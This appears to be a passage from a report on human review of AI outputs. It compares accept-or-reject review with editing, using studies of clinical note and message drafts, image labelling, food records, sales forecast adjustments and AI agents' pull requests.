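Vadehra and colleagues tried to predict editing time from the number and type of edits and the length of the sentence. Their best predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, so they explained about a third of the variation. Deciding whether a sentence was wrong at all also noticeably affected the time. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without them on medical texts, but the same proportion were faster with them on social media posts. The researchers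 suggest that highlights in medical texts led translators to check terminology, while the errors in social media posts were mostly stylistic and quick to fix.

Accept-or-reject review saves little time when most of the work is checking. To reject the letter because of the £300, the employee still has to know that the amount is wrong, and may have found the right amount in the process. A rejection without a note loses this information, which an edit would have recorded. The employee could add a note, but typing "should be £100" takes about as long as correcting the letter.

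### Training a detector without drawing boxes

Binary review can save a lot of time when judging an output is much faster than correcting it. In image recognition, for example, people traditionally drew a box around each object in a photograph to train a program to find dogs or bicycles. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) asked people only whether a box proposed by the program was right.

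Their method repeats three steps:

1. The program proposes one box for each kind of object in each photograph.
2. A person presses one key for yes or another for no. The right answer is yes if the area shared by the proposed box and the ideal one is at least half of the total area they cover.
3. The program learns from the accepted boxes and tries again on the other photographs. It no longer considers boxes that largely overlap with a rejected one.

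The researchers tested this with five people from their university and a standard set of 3,550 photographs. They compared the results with estimates of the time needed to draw the boxes, at 26 seconds per box without quality control and 42 seconds with it. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0% to 100% and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

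| Method | Human time | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checks | 5.8 hours | 45% |
| Checks that also name the type of error | 7.7 hours | 45% |
| Drawing every box | 33 to 53 hours | 51% |
| Drawing boxes for only 5.8 hours | 5.8 hours | 30% to 33% |

A yes-or-no check took 1.6 seconds on average. Dividing the total times by the time per check or per box gives about 13,000 checks for about 4,550 boxes, or nearly three checks per box. Yes-or-no review therefore took under 5 seconds per box, including the rejected proposals. When reviewers named the type of error, the program got more information and needed fewer checks, but each check took 2.4 seconds, so the total time went up.

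The detectors were slightly worse than those trained on hand-drawn boxes, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found a larger gap when they used a stronger neural network and more photographs (58% against 66%). Of people's yes verdicts, 14.8% were wrong. Most of these errors involved boxes close to the limit, which also took longer to judge. They did little harm because a detector can learn from a box that is nearly right, but a similarly small error in the amount a letter offers a customer would matter more.

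This result is now ten years old, and a tool that let people draw a box in under 5 seconds would remove the time advantage of yes-or-no checks. Papadopoulos and colleagues also did not test editing, in which a person would drag the edges of a proposed box into place. In their experiment, 43% of the first proposals were right. By a rough calculation, checking each proposal once and adjusting the wrong ones would be faster than repeated yes-or-no checks if each adjustment took less than about 5 seconds. Editing could also give every photograph a usable box, whereas the final boxes in the experiment were right in only 83% of photographs.

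### Telling the AI what to change

A person can also describe a correction and have the AI make it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, tested this with 30 people who corrected food records that an AI might produce from photographs of meals. For example, a record might list dairy milk when the drink was almond milk, or leave out the oil used to cook squash.

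Each participant corrected five records in MyFitnessPal, a commercial food-logging app, by searching its database and editing the entries by hand. They corrected another five in the researchers' own app by typing or speaking an instruction, choosing a suggested correction, or picking a picture of the right portion. The AI then produced a new record, which the participant could accept or send back with further instructions.

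| | Correcting by hand | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for five records | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Average clicks for five records | 43.7 | 21.4 |
| Median workload from 0 to 100 | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Average error in calories (kcal) | 102.8 | 72.1 |
| Average error in protein | 6.3 g | 6.8 g |
| Average error in carbohydrate | 11.9 g | 11.7 g |
| Average error in fat | 7.0 g | 5.7 g |

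The differences in protein, carbohydrate and fat could easily be due to chance. Clicks fell by 51% but time by only 21%, so the average time per click rose from about 7 seconds to about 12. As with the translators, physical effort fell without a proportional saving in time. The recordings don't separate time spent thinking of an instruction from time spent waiting for the AI or checking the new record.

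After the AI carries out an instruction, the person has to reread the whole record because one instruction can change several things. Replacing one kind of milk with another in a food record also changes the calories, fat and protein, which is convenient when the AI gets them right. But the AI may also change an item that the person didn't mention.

There are several reasons not to rely on the exact savings. Participants all corrected records by hand first, so practice may have made them faster with the AI. The two apps also used different databases and different software for estimating nutrients, which could explain the smaller error in calories. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues told participants what was in each meal, so they only had to judge the portions. The experiment therefore measures how quickly people make corrections they already know are needed, and leaves out most of the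 work of finding errors.

### When a binary decision saves work

Binary review saves work when nobody has to replace a rejected output. A proctor who rejects a false cheating alert has nothing more to do, and someone choosing examples to train a model can throw out the bad ones if there are plenty of others. Editing would only add work in these cases, unless the rejected examples contain something rare that the model needs to learn.

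If the output does need replacing, the comparison depends on who replaces it. When the model does, let p be the share of drafts that the reviewer rejects, and s the time each rejected draft takes up, including any wait for the next one. Editing then takes less time if correcting and rechecking a flawed draft takes less than

s / (1 − p)

With the assumed figures for the compensation letters, s is 2 minutes and p is 0.3, so editing is faster if it takes less than about 2.9 minutes per flawed draft. If p were 0.8, the limit would be 10 minutes, because the reviewer would read an average of four bad drafts for each good one. The formula assumes that new drafts are as likely to be wrong as old ones. Binary review does better if the model learns from each rejection, as the box-drawing program did, and worse if the model keeps making the same mistake.

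Accept-or-reject review is most likely to save time when people can spot an error at a glance but would need much longer to fix it, and when a new attempt is quick and has a good chance of being right. A badly drawn box is a good example. The method is less likely to save time on a letter with one wrong amount, because the error takes minutes to find but only a second to fix.

When a person has to write the replacement for a rejected draft, accept-or-reject review saves time only if starting again is quicker than repairing the draft. That can happen with a very bad draft, but a reviewer who is allowed to edit can also delete the draft and start again. In other cases, a quick rejection only postpones the work. If a colleague then has to read the file again to write the replacement, the reviewer's measured time will fall while the company spends more time on each letter.

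## Records of clinicians editing AI drafts

Hospital record systems log what staff do with AI drafts, so hospitals can measure reviewers' time and edits on a much larger scale than most experiments can. These records show how clinicians use editing on ordinary working days with real patients. In nearly all of them, clinicians could edit and approve a draft or discard it. No hospital gave some of its clinicians only accept and reject buttons, so the records can't directly show whether accept-or-reject review would leave fewer errors.

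### How a draft reaches the clinician

AI-drafted notes usually come from "ambient" systems, which use a microphone in the consulting room. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) review research on these systems in *For the record* and describe how they work. Software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's record. Some systems draft each section separately, so a clinician can use the AI's account of the symptoms but write the treatment plan from scratch.

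*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford's system for drafting replies to patients' messages. One model sorts each message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. A second model, GPT-4, then drafts a reply using the message, some facts from the patient's record and the note from the last visit. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply", which amounts to rejecting the draft and writing the reply oneself.

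### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of speech recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Two people reviewed each note, so the drop doesn't show how well a clinician alone corrects drafts. O'Kane and colleagues cite these figures as a reduction in clinically significant errors "from 63.6% to 7.8%", but the percentages are shares of notes, not of errors.

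The study covered 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016, years before ambient AI. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared every version of the note with their transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, even indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

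| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors in all notes | 468 | 41 | 21 |

The number of notes with significant errors fell by 121, and transcriptionists account for 106 of those. Physicians roughly halved the number of significant errors that remained, a useful improvement but a much smaller one than the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians using ambient AI usually have no transcriptionist, and this study doesn't show how well physicians would have done with the software's raw text. They might have read it more carefully or been overwhelmed by it.

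Some physicians seem to have barely read their notes before signing them. Transcriptionists put a row of question marks wherever they couldn't make out a word, and the physician was supposed to fill in the word. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

The study also suggests that rejection might help when a flawed draft has several errors. The software's flawed notes had an average of 3.4 significant errors each, so rejecting a note for one error would often have stopped others too. After the transcriptionists had finished, the average was 1.3. In the illustrative model of noticed and missed errors, editing does better when a flawed draft has only one error, so physicians at the second stage would have gained little by rejecting the whole note.

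### What clinicians change in ambient notes

Newer research covers drafts written by language models but has no recordings to check them against. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine. The sample was 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used systems from two companies. Many notes had more than one AI-drafted section, so the sample contained 314 pairs of draft and final text.

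A program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers grouped these into 713 edit units, each consisting of the sentences needed to understand a change. They labelled each unit with one or more of eleven codes.

| Content of the edit | Share of edit units |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
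| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context, such as living situation | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Replacing everyday words with medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

The high figures for clinical content don't mean that most edits corrected mistakes. The medication code, for example, covers any edit that adds, removes or changes information about a medicine. That includes correcting a wrong dose, adding a dose that nobody mentioned in the conversation, and cutting an accurate sentence about a drug irrelevant to the visit. No code covers moving or condensing text, so the table doesn't show how common those edits were.

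Guo and colleagues separate these purposes better in five themes, which they drew from the coded edits:

- Clinicians revised apparent factual discrepancies, such as a misspelled name, the wrong side of the body or a hospital stay that had really been a visit to the emergency department.
- They added details that their specialty needs. One hand surgeon's note gained measurements for individual fingers.
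- They changed how certain a statement sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to".
- They replaced conversational phrases with the usual language of medical records.
- They reorganised and shortened the text, turning long paragraphs into lists or moving a patient's surgical history to its own section.

The first theme is the closest to error correction, and the last is mostly about making notes easier to use. The others can be either. Writing "likely" may correct a claim that the evidence doesn't support, or it may be a cautious doctor's habit. The researchers treat replacing "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc" as a change of terminology, but the two phrases sound like different findings. Guo and colleagues don't count how often each theme occurred, so their study doesn't show what share of the editing corrected factual errors.

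The study also can't show how often clinicians edit, since the sample included only notes with edits. The researchers had no audio and didn't check whether the drafts or the changes were correct. If a clinician deleted "EEG not done", the AI may have misunderstood the conversation, or the clinician may have removed a true statement. The eight people who coded the edits agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

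*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* looks at why clinicians make these changes. Those who had to weigh several possible diagnoses, and whose notes insurers and lawyers scrutinized more, reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. Some edited heavily, and others used the AI only for the sections they trusted. A low edit rate may therefore mean that clinicians have stopped using the drafts that would have needed the most editing.

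### Why omissions are harder to find

A doctor who has just examined a patient's right knee may notice if the note puts the pain in the left, but a missing allergy is harder to spot because nothing in the note points to it, as with the condition missing from the compensation letter. To find the omission, the doctor has to remember the conversation or compare the note with a transcript. Some products keep the recording and transcript, but O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what the note left out.

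Zhou and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, though they concern single words instead of whole topics. The software produced 574 nonsense errors, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d". After both reviews, the notes had 12 such errors, or 2.1% of the original number. Missing words fell from 2,829 to 133, or 4.7% of the original number. These are net figures, because reviewers may have added errors of their own. In one case, a physician dictated that a patient should take oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", which left a sentence that still made sense, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

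Omissions are common in ambient notes too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found at least one omission in each of the six products tested. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes were hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation) and 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note wrongly left out. The researchers judged 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

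Serious omissions may outnumber serious hallucinations even though their rate is lower, because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence. If a transcript has five times as many sentences as the note, these rates imply about 4.5 serious omissions for every serious hallucination. The ratio of five is an assumption, but conversations tend to be much longer than notes.

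Clinicians also omit information. O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons, AI left out less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or invented material. The physicians in Seoul who wrote discharge notes by hand also left out many of the items missing from their AI drafts. So a draft with omissions may still be more complete than a note the clinician would have written alone.

### How often clinicians use drafted replies

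When clinicians can choose between an AI draft and a blank reply, most choose the blank reply. Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks in 2023 and found that they used an average of 20% of the drafts available. Pharmacists in primary care used 44%, while physicians and other senior practitioners in primary care used 15%. The 20% figure weights each clinician equally, however many replies they sent. The averages per clinician imply that roughly 1,400 of the 9,621 drafts were used, or about 14%.

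Other hospitals report similar rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at the University of Colorado used 12% of 21,323 drafts in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024). The review also describes a study by Afshar and colleagues that began with 27 physicians and later added 17 nurses. Use was 17.5% overall but 35.8% in the follow-up period with the nurses. The increase may have come from better drafts or from the messages that nurses answer.

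Clinicians seldom send AI drafts unedited. In Afshar and colleagues' study, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, about six in seven of the used drafts needed more than minimal changes. If clinicians could only accept or reject drafts, they would have had to write those replies themselves or send text they thought needed work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports low use and a nearly universal need for edits.

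Yan and colleagues used a different measure, which can make results look much higher. Physicians in their study could send, edit or reject a draft, and the researchers counted both sending and editing as acceptance. Hu and colleagues report that acceptance rose significantly after changes to the instructions for the model. But a draft that a physician rewrote almost completely would count as accepted, as heavily rewritten drafts do in the approval rates of companies that use AI to answer customers.

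### More reading and longer replies

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) measured time more rigorously than most studies. At the University of California San Diego, 52 physicians volunteered to try AI drafts. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to get access immediately and the other 27 to get it three weeks later. They compared both groups with 70 physicians who had no access, across 10,679 replies in all.

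| | Estimated change with access to drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading before starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time from starting a reply to sending it | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Physicians had more to read because the draft appeared next to the patient's message. Before the trial, they typically spent about 26 seconds reading and about 70 seconds replying. Based on those times, the estimated changes amount to about 6 more seconds of reading and about 4 fewer seconds of writing, though the reduction in writing time could easily be due to chance. The estimates cover all replies by physicians with access to drafts, including replies that didn't start from one, so a large reduction on a few replies could have little effect on the average.

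Longer replies may contain more useful information or just more pleasantries, and editing can shorten a draft while adding medical judgement. In one example, a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the AI's 103-word draft mentioned an X-ray or physical therapy as possibilities. In a 59-word reply, the physician kept the opening about the knee, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

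In another example, the draft had 160 words and the physician's reply had 173, but the content differed more than the length. The draft included an offer to prescribe a new dose of a weight-loss medicine. The physician was worried about its strength and asked about side effects instead. The draft also included a promise to review the patient's records to see whether more tests were needed. The physician reviewed them and replied that none were. An edit count would record this completed review as a few changed words.

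Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in the time clinicians at Stanford spent on each reply. Clinicians took an average of 11.8 seconds longer per reply during the pilot, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 6 seconds faster to 29 seconds slower. Ten nurses in gastroenterology spent about 50 seconds less reading and 40 seconds more writing. That group is too small to support conclusions about nurses in general, but its results show how measuring only reading or only writing could suggest a large saving or loss when the total hardly changed.

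### Estimated editing at Dartmouth

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much clinicians would edit AI drafts. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural hospital system connected with Dartmouth College, but the clinicians' replies weren't edited AI drafts, and the hospital didn't use the researchers' models for live messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the hospital's patient portal as one that uses AI to draft replies, and adds that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own, but the paper doesn't measure time.

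The researchers used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew their test messages from the rest. They had AI models draft replies to patients and compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. Another model looked for matching content, sentence by sentence. Anything in the clinician's reply but not in the draft counted as an expected addition, and anything only in the draft counted as an expected deletion. The score is

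2 × matching content / (content of the draft + content of the clinician's reply)

Suppose the clinician's reply has 10 sentences, the draft has 20, and 4 of them match. The score is 8/30, or 27%. Turning the draft into the reply takes 22 changes (16 deletions and 6 additions). Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply from scratch would take 30, so editing the draft takes 27% fewer changes.

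This is what Seegmiller and colleagues mean when they say the best models would reduce edits by 25% to 26%. But a clinician who clicks "start blank reply" only has to write 10 sentences and has none to delete. Starting from the draft instead means writing 4 fewer sentences but deleting 16. That saves time only if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter as long as writing one, and even then the time spent reading the draft could cancel the saving. Dartmouth's claim about editing time is therefore plausible, but nobody in the study timed the editing.

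The best commercial model scored 26% on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real messages, the smaller models the researchers ran themselves averaged between 9% and 14%, depending on the adaptation method. One clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another clinician, scored only 24%. A low score can therefore mean that clinicians would answer the same message differently, not that the draft is wrong. Real editors may also make fewer changes than the score suggests, because anchoring can lead them to keep wording and advice they wouldn't have written.

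The comparison is more useful for showing what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training. Some clinicians were following a list of themes that included such questions, which may have raised their figure. Still, a busy physician could easily send a polite, accurate draft without noticing that it should have asked how long a patient's pain had lasted.

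Two other studies provide different kinds of evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 messages from Stanford, nearly the same number as at Dartmouth, each with an AI draft from live use and the clinician's final reply. These records are closer to observed editing, although a reply written from scratch would look like a heavily edited draft unless the researchers knew which button the clinician had clicked. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated how much editing drafts for 51 messages would need. These ratings, which measure expected rather than actual editing, favoured two hospital-run systems over drafts from the records company Epic.

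### What logs cannot show

As with other edit rates, these logs measure changes, not accuracy. A physician who sent a draft unchanged after 20 seconds may have recognised a routine answer or not read it, and one who corrected a sentence may have missed an error in another.

Even the clicks are hard to interpret. Garcia and colleagues count a draft as used when a clinician clicks "start with draft", so their count would include a clinician who then deletes all of it. A clinician who reads the draft, clicks "start blank reply" and repeats its advice from memory counts as not having used it. Anchoring could carry an error from the draft into that reply, even though the log would show the draft as rejected.

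Recorded times can also overstate how long clinicians spend reading drafts. Zhou and colleagues define physician review time as the time between the note's return and the signature. It averaged more than four and a half days, far longer than anyone spent reading. Message logs count the time a clinician spends on the phone with a draft open as reading time. Garcia and colleagues excluded times over 3,000 seconds, but a five-minute interruption would remain.

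Patients get even less information. At San Diego, messages that started from a draft included a default line saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the text. In one published example, the AI's draft already contained this line, so a physician who sent it unread would still have told the patient that they had reviewed it.

Checking whether edited messages are correct takes time, because someone has to compare a sample with the patient's record, including messages that clinicians sent unchanged. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians at one organisation rated 356 of 7,545 AI notes (4.7%) for errors. Clinicians who rate notes from their own consultations know what happened, but they may overlook the same omissions again.

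### Feeling relieved without saving time

Clinicians often report that drafts help them even when logs show no time saved. At Stanford, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and the work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. After the pilot, clinicians still tended to agree that the drafts saved time, although the logs showed no significant change. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from which clinicians responded or from enthusiasm for a new tool.

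Starting from a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long. In Yan and colleagues' study, 72% of clinicians who answered a survey thought the drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

The pattern is similar for ambient notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Most studies without a control group also found that clinicians spent less time writing notes. But in a trial that compared two products with ordinary practice, only one saved more time than ordinary practice, and the changes were modest. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology, reports that such systems save a few minutes a day.

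Lower reported effort isn't evidence of better review. Doctors may find the work easier because they no longer type routine sentences, or because they have stopped checking the dose in every draft. A hospital may still reasonably decide that less exhausted staff are worth paying for.

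## Records from forecasting and software work

Hospital logs record what clinicians changed in a draft, but rarely whether the change was right. Edits to sales forecasts are easier to check, because a company can keep both the software's forecast and the version its staff approved, then compare the two with actual sales.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Most of the details below come from an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). Three companies made medicines, food or household products and forecast sales monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. At each company, software predicted each product's sales from past sales. Staff from departments such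 as marketing and production then met to agree on a final figure, using what they knew about factors such as promotions and the weather.

The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The retailer changed 14% in one group of products and 8% in another.

Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 units, and the staff raise this to 1,200 because of a promotion. If the company sells 1,150, the errors are

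before: |1,000 − 1,150| / 1,150 = 13.0%

after: |1,200 − 1,150| / 1,150 = 4.3%

Suppose staff raise a product's sales forecast from 1,000 to 1,200 because of a promotion. If it sells 1,050, they were right to raise the forecast but raised it too far, and the error grows from 4.8% to 14.3%. If it sells 960, they changed it in the wrong direction, and the error grows from 4.2% to 25%. The change helps only if sales are above 1,100, halfway between the two forecasts, so staff need to know roughly how much the promotion will increase sales, not just that it will.

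The table gives median errors for the forecasts that staff changed. The column headed "Previous period's sales" shows the error if the company had assumed that sales would match the previous period's.

| Change | Software's forecast | After the change | Previous period's sales | Changed in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% | 28% |
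| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% | 21% |

Downward changes helped at both the manufacturers and the retailer. Upward changes helped the manufacturers a little in the typical case, but some were so badly wrong that the mean error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. At the retailer, upward changes doubled the median error.

Fildes and colleagues blame optimism for much of the problem with upward changes, but the retailer's staff also seem to have confused forecasting sales with deciding how much to stock. Raising a forecast to avoid empty shelves may be a sensible stocking decision, but the result still counts as a bad forecast, much as a lender's deliberate risk can look like a mistake when measured against the credit model.

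Small changes were less reliable than large ones. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by less than the median amount, they chose the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. For the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. Staff probably make large changes when they have definite news, such as a promotion, and small ones on a hunch.

A simulated ban on the smaller half of changes didn't reliably help. For the manufacturers' downward changes, it would have increased the mean error from 29.8% to 36.0% in forecasts kept aside for testing. A small change in the wrong direction does little harm, and many small downward changes were right.

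The researchers also simulated halving every change. This reduced the median error of the retailer's upward changes from 41.8% to 31.1%, but increased the median error of its downward changes from 19.4% to 23.2%. A single limit for all changes would have blocked some of the staff's best corrections, because the staff, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, had information the software lacked.

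### Editing a forecast or replacing it

The records also allow a rough comparison with accept-or-reject review. If staff had rejected the forecasts they changed and accepted the rest, and the software had replaced each rejected forecast with the previous period's sales, the manufacturers' median errors would have been about 25%, compared with 16% to 18% with editing. The retailer's would have fallen from 43.2% to 20.9% for forecasts that staff raised, and from 20.9% to 14.7% for those they lowered.

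This fits the illustrative model of noticed and missed errors, in which the result depends on whether a corrected draft is better than its replacement. It isn't a fair trial, though, because staff who could only reject might have rejected different forecasts, and staff had only provisional figures for the latest sales when they made their forecasts. The retailer's software was also poor, and better software would have given staff less to correct. Even for the forecasts that staff left alone, the software's median error was slightly higher than if the previous week's sales had been used as the forecast.

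Such records are limited evidence because staff chose which forecasts to change. At the manufacturers, the median error was 13.6% for forecasts staff left alone and about 16% to 18% for those they changed. Staff had picked the harder cases, where the software's own errors had been about 20%, so the higher error doesn't mean that their changes made the forecasts worse. Comparing each changed forecast with the software's original avoids this problem, but it can't show what would have happened if the same people had changed the other forecasts too, or if the company had let fewer people make changes.

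Prices and orders are harder to study than forecasts. Sales are roughly the same whichever forecast a company writes down, unless it stocks too little to meet demand. But if a manager changes a recommended price from £20 to £25, the company sees only what it sells at £25, not what it would have sold at £20. High sales could mean that the manager judged the price well, or that the manager raised prices only for products that were already popular. Researchers can solve most of this problem by randomly choosing who can make changes, as in the experiment that gave some lenders a slider for adjusting credit limits.

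### What happens to code written by AI agents

Programmers usually propose changes to shared software through a *pull request*, which shows others the new code. Reviewers can comment or ask for corrections, and they or the author can add further changes, each saved as a *commit*. Someone then either merges the code into the project or closes the request without merging it. Pull requests therefore work much like edit-and-approve review, except that the person who corrects the code is often not the one who approves it.

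In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 157 open-source projects. They compared them with 567 that the same people submitted to the same projects without it. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
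| Merged with a single commit | 46% | 53% |
| Merged after further commits | 38% | 38% |
| Closed without merging | 16% | 9% |

The merge rate for Claude Code was 84%, but like the approval rate for the compensation letters, it includes work that somebody changed first. Watanabe and colleagues treat a single commit as a sign that nobody revised the code, which is only roughly true. A developer may have corrected Claude's code before submitting it, or replaced the first commit instead of adding a second. A second commit may also be a planned next step, not a correction.

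Of the 214 Claude Code requests merged after further commits, 48% received at least one bug fix, which is about one in five of all Claude Code requests merged. In one case, the agent's code only gave a warning when it failed to handle a file properly, and the revision made the program stop instead. Other revisions updated documentation (29%), reorganised the code without changing what it did (27%), corrected its style (23%) or added tests (16%). These categories overlap, and the two people who sorted the revisions agreed on only 64% of the labels before discussing them.

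Watanabe and colleagues present the revisions as evidence that human oversight is needed, but Claude helped write them in 41% of the revised requests. In those cases, a person may have found the fault and told Claude to fix it, though the commits don't show who noticed it.

Rejections were even less informative. People closed 59 of the 92 rejected requests without giving a reason. Among the other 33, the most common reason was that the project had chosen another solution (11 requests), and five had been opened only to run automatic checks. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections had more to do with the project's circumstances than with flaws in the code. That may be true of the explained rejections, but the reasons for the other 59 are unknown.

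Larger datasets show lower merge rates. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that projects merged 76.8% of 31,268 agent pull requests and 82.8% of 6,135 human ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers only projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, which merged 6,774 of 11,048 agent requests, or 61%. Popular projects may be stricter, or people may send them more unwanted code, so the difference between the two agent merge rates is weak evidence about the agents themselves.

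These larger datasets also suggest that closing a request without comment is normal. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected agent requests had no comments on particular lines of code. A rejection also does not prove that the code was wrong, since only 35.7% of the rejected agent requests studied by Peralta and colleagues reflected a clear failure by the agent.

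People may check AI-written documentation too little. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) examined 1,478 documentation requests from agents and found that developers accepted an average of 86.8% of the agents' line edits. In 34.5% of cases, no human later deleted anything from the files the agents had added to, which may mean that the text was good or that nobody read it. Automated tests don't catch a wrong instruction in a manual, so it can go unnoticed until a user follows it.

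### Errors found after merging

Researchers have to follow code after approval to measure its residual errors. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent requests for 30 days. They looked for later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then used an AI judge to decide whether each fix corrected the earlier change. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the fixes the judge had accepted were genuine.

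By this measure, 4.5% of the merged agent requests needed a fix. Over a shared period, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a merged request needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. These percentages probably undercount errors, because they leave out any that nobody found within a month or that someone fixed in another way. The agents' code dates from late 2024 to mid-2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

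Within a project, requests that took ten times as many commits to finish had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix later. Difficult changes probably need more work both before and after merging, so the extra commits may not have caused the errors. But the pattern supports treating one correction as a sign that there may be more errors to find, as the better reviewer in the illustrative model does.

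The study can't show how many of these errors a different review interface would have stopped. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agent requests had no recorded human review, and being able to edit code makes no difference if nobody reads it.

### More code for the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how review can become less thorough even when the interface allows comments and corrections. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

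By the end, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

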